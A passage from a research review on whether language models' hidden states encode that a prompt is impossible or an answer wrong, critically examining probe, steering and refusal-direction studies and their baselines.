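Gemma-3-4B answered 34 of 49 impossible code prompts, the highest rate of the eight combinations, even though it was the case best aligned with refusal. If poor alignment caused models to answer impossible questions, this case should have had the lowest rate. One case can't settle the matter, but it suggests that alignment with the refusal direction doesn't determine whether a model reports the fault.

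There was also no strong reason to expect alignment, since a model should answer "What is 12 ÷ 0?" with "undefined" but decline a harmful request. As Du and Hu acknowledge, a low cosine rules out only one way the signal could affect the reply.

Du and Hu also asked whether instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had separated the impossibility direction from the refusal direction. They compared six tuned models with their base versions. The impossibility direction already worked in the base models, with an average AUC of 0.977, so models don't need instruction tuning to acquire the signal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was low both before and after tuning, rising by 0.037 on average. For Qwen3-8B it rose from about zero to 0.109. In one pair, the base model refused harmful requests too rarely for Du and Hu to verify its refusal direction.

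### Steering as a test of use

To test whether the impossibility direction affects replies, Du and Hu steered four models with it, changing the latest token's hidden state at one layer each time the model generated a token. They added the direction on sound prompts to see whether the model would start calling them invalid, and subtracted it on impossible prompts that the model had recognised to see whether it would start answering them. They compared each result with the effect of a random vector of the same size, and counted replies that collapsed into gibberish as unchanged.

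The table shows the effect of adding the direction on sound prompts in Mistral-7B. The dose is in standard deviations of the prompts' ordinary scores along the direction.

| Dose | Code: extra replies switched (points) | Code: gibberish | Mathematics: extra replies switched (points) | Mathematics: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 0% | −2.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0% | 18.4 | 2% |
| 20 | 12.5 | 2% | 32.7 | 6% |
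| 40 | 35.4 | 0% | 0.0 | 92% |

Adding or subtracting the direction in the four models gives 16 tests on mathematics and code, and the best effect exceeds 30 points in ten of them. On code, the effect grows with the amount added or subtracted, as it should if the direction matters, while on mathematics it grows until the model breaks down.

The comparison with random vectors shows that the direction is special, but the doses are very large. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.939 would put the averages for impossible and sound prompts about 2.2 standard deviations apart. Raising the rate at which models called sound prompts invalid by more than 30 percentage points took doses of 20 or 40 standard deviations, at least nine times that gap. Subtracting the direction took doses of 5 to 20 standard deviations. Steering this strong can put a model in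 a state that no ordinary prompt produces, so it is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary prompts.

A gentler experiment would fit the question better. A researcher could take an impossible prompt that the model recognises, lower its score to the average for sound prompts, and see whether the model starts answering. The erasure experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues was similar, but only at the last layer.

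If the signal is present but too weak to affect the reply, strengthening it should reduce made-up answers to impossible prompts. Du and Hu tested this on 16 models with a simpler automatic scoring method. At the best steering strength for each model, made-up answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points on mathematics and 9 on code. Choosing the best strength inflates these modest gains a little. Strong steering also made one model reject many sound prompts. In an earlier run that detected refusals by keyword, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rejection rate by 86 percentage points on impossible mathematics prompts and 81 points on sound ones, compared with a random vector.

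The results are weaker still outside mathematics and code. In the same 16-model test, steering reduced made-up answers by only 0.4 points on SQuAD questions that the passage couldn't answer. Du and Hu tested only detection, not steering, on questions with false premises. In eight models, the direction from the mathematics prompts separated these questions from sound ones with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.90. The direction was therefore barely useful in some models, and the results don't show whether steering would work on false premises.

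### Separate probes for the problem and the reply

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tried to separate what a model represents about a problem from what it writes. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing information or adding a contradiction. For seven models, they trained a "knowledge probe" to predict whether the problem was solvable and a "verbalization probe" to predict whether the model's reply treated it as solvable.

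The knowledge probes had AUCs of 0.655 to 0.872, and the verbalization probes had AUCs of 0.831 to 0.937. The cosine similarity between the knowledge and verbalization directions ranged from 0.255 to 0.647. When a model made up an answer instead of abstaining, the verbalization score changed more than the knowledge score. Xiros and colleagues conclude that knowledge and verbalization are distinct and that made-up answers mostly reflect a change in verbalization.

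Xiros and colleagues probed 20 evenly spaced tokens from each written solution, rather than the last token of the prompt. If the model has already written "this problem cannot be solved" halfway through, a probe can detect those words, so the results by position are more useful here. In the reasoning models, the knowledge probe performed above chance from the earliest tokens and stayed roughly flat, while the verbalization probe started lower and later overtook it. This fits the idea that some information about solvability is available early, before the model settles on what to write.

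Calling this probe "knowledge" also assumes what the study needs to show. The probe's labels record whether each problem is solvable, regardless of what the model represents. If a model always judged solvability correctly in its replies, both probes would have identical labels and the cosine between their directions would be 1. A model that often gets solvability wrong will have a lower cosine, whether it lacks the information or fails to use it. Low cosines are also common between directions for supposedly the same property. Noël, for example, found an average of 0.37 across different framings of a test.

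A similar problem affects the claim that knowledge stays stable. When the prompt hinted that a problem might be unsolvable, the verbalization probe's prediction often flipped alone, for example on 24.0% of unsolvable problems in Qwen3-4B, compared with 10.2% for the knowledge probe. But Xiros and colleagues trained each probe on solutions written with and without hints. Hints don't change whether a problem is solvable, so training pushed the knowledge probe toward predictions that don't depend on them. The verbalization labels did change with the hints, so that probe's predictions had to change too.

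One of their examples asks how many licence plates have two different letters that must be the same, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170. The knowledge probe scored the problem at +0.72, which Xiros and colleagues read as a sign that the model recognised the contradiction. If this is an ordinary logistic regression score, it corresponds to a 67% probability that the problem was unsolvable. But 81% of the training examples came from unsolvable problems, so unless they weighted the classes equally, a probe that had learned nothing would give 81% for every problem. The score would then mean this problem looked more solvable than average.

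Steering two Qwen models by adding the directions made them abstain more often on unsolvable problems. At high steering strengths, it also made Qwen3-4B abstain on 60% to 80% of solvable problems, up from about 1%. Xiros and colleagues largely avoided this by steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe detected unsolvability. In Gemma and Llama, steering moved the probe scores but had no measurable effect on how often the models abstained. For those models, there is good evidence that solvability is decodable but no evidence that the decoded directions control the reply.

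### Reasoning models that don't stop

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, during which they can find a fault in the prompt that they missed at first. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested five such models on mathematics problems with missing or unrealistic conditions. Although the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, the models did so on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the unanswerable problems.

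R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed most often by running out of tokens rather than by making up an answer. It abstained correctly on 16.9% of the problems and made up an answer to 27.8%. On the remaining 55.3%, it reached the 10,000-token limit before finishing, often after writing that information seemed to be missing.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could abstain correctly when interrupted. If one abstention at any interruption is enough, some of these successes could be due to chance, since a model that abstained at random 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of abstaining at least once in ten interruptions. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable. The models often explained it correctly,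 but by then they had been told that the question had a fault.

Liu and colleagues also trained probes on hidden activations from the chain of thought. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. Part of the rise may come from words in the chain of thought that mention the missing information. The models may also detect many of these faults only by working on the problem, in which case a probe at the last prompt token would miss them.

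When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, Liu and colleagues inserted a written warning into the chain of thought and prompted the model to finish early. Correct abstentions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. Without the warning, abstentions reached only 26.1%. The probe determined when to intervene, but the model responded to a written instruction, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction the probe found.

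### Errors in worked solutions

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Probes distinguished altered from correct contexts with AUCs of at least 0.985 in all five model variants. Probes trained on four types of error still detected the fifth with an AUC above 0.91, so they don't depend entirely on features specific to one type. The four variants without extended reasoning gave 258 replies each, and none contained any hedging.

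The same probes couldn't predict whether the error would spoil the final answer, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, and the errors lowered this by 4 to 8 points, so there were probably few cases on which to test the prediction. Goel and colleagues then had the models redo the suspect step. The share of altered problems that the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't rise to match. They claim only that the error is decodable and leave open whether the model uses it.

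In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) probed models' own solutions for signs that the final answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUC was 0.95 at the end of a complete solution and 0.787 after only the first step, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that read the text of that step. When Yuan and colleagues asked for a confidence rating out of 5, the average was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

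Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers:

- Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score from 12 attempts gave 62% accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B, while taking the most common answer gave 75%.
- Asking the model to try again when the probe raised an alarm didn't help.
- Mixing in hidden states from a correct solution reduced accuracy to as little as 0%.

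They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer that registers a fever but can't cure it.

This conclusion is too strong. Detecting that a calculation has gone wrong doesn't supply the right one, so a model could use the signal to hedge, for instance, and still be unable to fix its answer. Mixing hidden states from two different texts can also disrupt the model's output whether or not the error signal has a causal role. A better test would check whether steering changes how often the model expresses doubt or rechecks its work.

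The first-step result may also reflect how hard the problem is. Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and the wrong solutions scored higher on average. But they had only 13 to 24 suitable problems per model, and in Qwen2.5-14B the difference was small.

For an impossible prompt, the model only has to report that there is no valid answer, which is much simpler than correcting a faulty solution. Steering could therefore work for impossible prompts even if it can't repair bad reasoning, so the studies of worked solutions are weak evidence against Du and Hu. Those studies do show that a probe can find errors almost perfectly without providing a way to correct the result.

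### What "the model knows" can mean

Du and Hu define "the model knows" as shorthand for a linearly accessible signal in the hidden state before the reply. This definition is clear but weak, since a signal for the digit 0 would satisfy it for 84 ÷ 0.

Singular matrices give better evidence that a model registers the fault. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has no inverse because the first row is twice the second, but it would have one if the second row were (1, 3). No single number reveals the fault, so a probe that succeeds across many such pairs of matrices is probably reading the result of a comparison the model made. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC for singular matrices is 0.958.

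People also use "knows" for information that someone would give if asked in the right way. In this sense, o4-mini knew about most of the flaws it ignored, since it pointed out 74.2% of them when the prompt told it to check. This means the model could work out that the flaws were there, but it may not have checked the problem at all when it gave its original answer.

The word is more apt if the signal normally influences what the model does. If a model recognises some impossible prompts and answers others, its replies should then change as the signal rises or falls within its usual range. The steering results make this plausible for code in Mistral-7B, although the steering strengths were far outside that range. They do not support it for solvability in the Gemma and Llama models that Xiros and colleagues tested.

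A single model can answer different impossible problems for different reasons. One direction in Mistral-7B's hidden states separates division by zero from ordinary division almost perfectly, so if the model gives a number for 84 ÷ 0, it probably had usable information about the fault but didn't act on it. For singular matrices, the same direction gives an AUC of 0.554, which is close to chance. If the model gives an inverse for a singular matrix, the simplest explanation is that it didn't register the fault, unless some other direction carries the information.

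## An erroneous input and a wrong answer are different targets

A singular matrix has no inverse, so if a model writes one down, the trouble started with the prompt. Models also get perfectly good questions wrong. Researchers often use "error detection" for both problems, but a probe that solves one may be of little help with the other, because a faulty prompt can get a good reply and a sound prompt a bad one:

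| | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sound prompt | "What is 12 ÷ 4?" The model answers 3. | "Who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards?" Qwen3-1.7B names the wrong actor. |
| Faulty prompt | "What is 12 ÷ 0?" The model answers that it has no value. | "What is cot(−540°)?" The model answers 0. |

The Oscar question, whose answer is Rod Steiger, comes from Kazei's benchmark. A researcher can label a prompt as faulty without running any model. To label wrong answers, the researcher has to generate and grade a model's replies, and the labels hold only for that model and the settings used.

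Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts are faulty, and that the model responds badly to 25 of those and to 190 of the other 950. A perfect fault detector would flag only the 50 faulty prompts, so it would catch 25 of the 215 bad replies, or 12%. Its AUC would be 1 for faults but only 0.54 for bad replies. Garg and Beck's probes for damaged text showed a smaller gap, with AUCs near 1 for damage and 0.78 for failure to recover from it.

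### Wrong answers that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied wrong answers to prompts that contain no errors. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 12,293 prompts that ask for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly.

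They then divided the wrong answers by whether the model had relied on something it had learned about the person. A model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that puts Barack Obama's birth in Chicago is using a real association between the two, but for the wrong question. (Cheang and colleagues' example of a correct use of this association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself wrong.)

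They assigned the labels as follows:

1. Run the prompt and save the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it again with attention to the person's name blocked, and save the new probabilities.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved.
4. Call a wrong answer "associated" if they moved further than they did on average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

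JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that t-SNE also uses. It is 0 when P and Q are identical. For LLaMA-3-8B, the rule gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues tested several ways of distinguishing each type of error from correct answers. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. The AUCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

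| Score based on | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Last token of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral-7B gave similar results, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the last prompt token. The 0.93 is less impressive given that page views alone reach 0.87 (last row) without any access to the model.

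#### The proposed mechanism

Cheang and colleagues explain the difference using the route traced by Geva and colleagues, in which early layers gather facts at the subject's tokens and attention then carries them to the last token. With unassociated errors, less information about the person arrives, so the last-token vectors stay close to what the template alone would produce and resemble one another. Their average cosine similarity is still about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors.

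A t-SNE plot of layer 25 shows the unassociated errors in their own cluster and the associated errors scattered among the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues also calculated separability directly from the hidden states. The silhouette score against correct answers was 0.397 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated ones. The Davies–Bouldin index, which is lower when groups are tight and far apart, was 0.93 for unassociated errors and 14.22 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues probed the last layer, and the probe's AUC of 0.69 for associated errors might have been higher at a middle layer.

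They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. A training experiment supports this. After they trained LLaMA to decline the prompts behind unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new prompts of that type. It declined the prompts behind associated errors and those it had previously answered correctly at similar rates, 28% and 29.5%.

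#### Do the labels build in the result?

The labels depend on how much information flows from the person's name to the last token. Correct answers also depend on that flow, so it is unsurprising that the last-token vectors of associated errors look like those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results are expected for this reason. They reply that two other tests, corrupting the hidden states at the person's name and at the last token, independently showed the same pattern.

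The reply is only partly convincing. In all four templates, the only word after the name is "is". Corrupting the name's hidden states can therefore affect the answer only through the attention links that the labelling step blocked, so this test largely repeats the labelling. Corrupting the last token is a more independent test.

The cut-off also makes the AUCs hard to interpret. Every associated error lies above the average shift for correct answers, while the correct answers lie on both sides of it. Suppose half of the correct answers lie above the average, with shifts similar to those of the associated errors. A score based only on the size of the shift would then rank half of the comparisons correctly and the rest at chance, for an AUC of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A probe could therefore reach 0.69 without any information about truth. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal shifts would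 remove this problem.

### Errors a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar weakness with labels that don't involve attention. They call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer, in meaning, in its most likely reply and in 15 further random samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUCs were:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
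|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on another model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Disagreement between samples cannot detect these errors, because they are defined as errors on which the samples agree. The probe's decline is more informative. It was steeper, from 0.91 to 0.73, when Tan and colleagues trained the probe on trivia and tested it on SciQ. Their probe was a small neural network applied to the last token of the combined question and answer, so even a probe that can draw on the answer has trouble with these errors.

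Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The second model helps because models rarely share these self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Tan and colleagues gave the second model the finished answer, so their method can't warn of an error before the first model replies.

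### Correct code or an easy task?

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports a probe that predicts from the last prompt token whether a program will pass its tests. On Qwen3-4B's first attempts at 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the probe had an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and correcting for it lowered the probe's AUC to 0.842.

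The study controlled only for length, although its tasks ranged from easy to hard. Suppose equal numbers of tasks are easy, medium and hard, and the model passes 85%, 35% and 5% of them, respectively. A score that records only the difficulty level would then have an AUC of 0.87. These pass rates are invented, but their average, 42%, is close to the study's 40%.

Two details of the study suggest that difficulty explains much of the result. After a failure, the model had up to four more attempts, with its previous code and the error message in the prompt, but it solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it had failed. Most of the failures therefore seem to have come from tasks beyond its ability rather than from slips. Each attempt also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so some programs may have failed because they were cut off, and a probe could predict that from the kind of task.

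According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most reports that hidden states predict correct reasoning lack a control for problem difficulty, even though difficulty can also be decoded from hidden states.

When replies are sampled, a prompt probe can at best estimate the model's chance of success, so it can't avoid measuring difficulty to some extent. That estimate is much more useful if it captures what is hard for this particular model than if it only repeats a difficulty rating the developer could get elsewhere. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares probes for the model's own success with probes for difficulty estimated from human performance, and concludes that the hidden states encode difficulty specific to the model. However, linear probes did worse when models reasoned at length. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe predicted whether the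 majority of five answers would be right with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for a small neural network.

A probe may mostly reflect the question even after the model has started to reply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict which multiple-choice option a model would give. On 155 wrong answers, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's actual choice 17.4% of the time. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

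### Wrong answers and refusals

If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ended, the labels "answered wrongly" and "mentions a recent year" apply to almost the same questions. Kazei designed a benchmark to separate the two labels by adding 153 obscure questions about earlier events, whose answers were probably in the training data. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about later events.

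A probe for correct answers beat the best text baseline by only 2.4 percentage points on the full benchmark. That baseline included the question's category, which serves as a rough difficulty rating. On this evidence, Qwen's hidden states add little information about correctness beyond what is in the question and its category.

The probe for Llama 3.2 3B had a much larger lead over the text baselines. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, it led by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the probe for a Qwen model larger than Llama gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama also declined to answer far more questions, which counted as not answering correctly, but its probe still led by 20.8 points on PopQA when those questions were excluded. When Kazei moved the probes between datasets, Llama's kept 81%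 of its advantage over always guessing the most common label, while those for Qwen and Gemma lost all of theirs.

Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. That is plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) also reports a signal that transfers. In models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, a direction trained on trivia questions predicted whether the model would answer other sets of factual questions correctly, and its score correlated strongly with "I don't know" replies.

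For Qwen, the probe that separates refusals from wrong answers did better, but its direction mostly reflects the "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei added this direction to the hidden states for 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. At a strength of 0.9 times the hidden state's length, 97% of the replies opened like refusals, but most of these went on to give an answer, and only 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing any hidden state also produced refusals about a third of the time. When Kazei subtracted the direction on questions the model had declined, most replies became wrong answers, so the refusals had not been replacing correct answers.

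Kazei also looked for a sign of the wrong answers themselves, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state with a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. One feature was active on every refusal, but no feature marked wrong answers in a comparable way. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in these hidden states, so the rest could still contain such a sign.

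### Planted bugs and real mistakes

Ribeiro and colleagues show that a direction for faults in code may not identify the mistakes models make when writing code. In their tests, the program is part of the prompt, so a bug in it is a fault in the input. They tested 576 combinations of method, token position, prompt wording, training data, benchmark and model. For each, they measured how often the direction picked the one correct program out of four, where guessing gives 25%.

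No combination was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52% with training data from the same benchmark, 35% with data from another benchmark, and 22% with tasks and programs written by a language model. The drop was smaller on HumanEval, from 50% with data from the same benchmark to 43% with data from another benchmark and 42% with model-written data.

Ribeiro and colleagues then made matched pairs by planting a single bug in each correct program, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. They expected this to give a cleaner direction. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated new pairs of this type with 83.3% accuracy. But its accuracy in choosing among the benchmark's own candidates was 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for directions trained on real failed attempts. Choosing the layer using the benchmark's data raised the 19.6% to only 32.9%. Rewriting the buggy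 programs in a different style didn't help.

Matched pairs are still the right way to show that a probe responds to a planted fault. But a model's failed attempt may use the wrong algorithm throughout, and there is no reason to expect a direction trained on small edits to detect that.

### How much of the signal is confidence?

A model's output probabilities give some indication of whether it will be right, and anyone with access to hidden states can compute them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that a simple confidence score beat the hidden-state probe in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found a smaller difference. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the AUC was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the probability of the completed program, while the probe was marginally ahead for another code model.

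In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much probe scores overlap with the model's confidence. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of ordinary text. Loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between probe score and loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden-state vector. Across 14 models, such controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. This figure may differ for probes that predict whether an answer is true.

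What remained had little practical value in GPT-2. When the probe and the confidence score each flagged 20% of tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9% of all errors. With random flags in place of the probe's, that share would have been 13.0%. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probe performed close to chance in three models, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57.

A probe's one remaining advantage over the probability of a whole answer is that it works before the model has written anything. But the probabilities for the reply's first token are available at the same time as the last prompt token's hidden state, so a study of prompt probes should include them as a baseline, along with text features and difficulty.

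### What a warning before the reply can catch

Cheang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how a last-token probe would help a user. For the best-known people in their data, LLaMA-3-8B answered 52% of prompts correctly, made unassociated errors on 34%, and made associated errors on 14%. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. The estimate assumes that both rates hold for well-known people and that the probe flags associated errors as rarely as correct answers.

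Out of 100 prompts, about 66 then pass without a warning, and 17 or 18 of those get a wrong answer. The error rate falls from 48% to 27%, but about three quarters of the remaining errors are associated ones. A high score is good evidence that the model has little to recall. When the score is low, the model has something to recall, but it may be the answer to a different question. For the least-known people, only about 1% of errors were associated, so the same probe would miss far fewer errors.

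The probe will also miss many mistakes that arise while the model is writing, because it uses the hidden state at the last prompt token, before those mistakes have been made. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on hidden states from the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B. Even at the end of the reasoning, with a cut-off of 0.5, it missed 81% of the failures in which a single step had made the right answer unreachable, and 47% of those in which the model could still have recovered.

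A developer who wants to detect both problems should train one probe on faulty and sound prompts and another on right and wrong answers to sound prompts. If the first probe suggests that a prompt is faulty, the system can ask the user to correct it. If the second suggests that a sound question is too hard for the model, the system can look up the answer or pass the question to a stronger model. Questions about well-known subjects need an outside check even when neither probe gives a warning.
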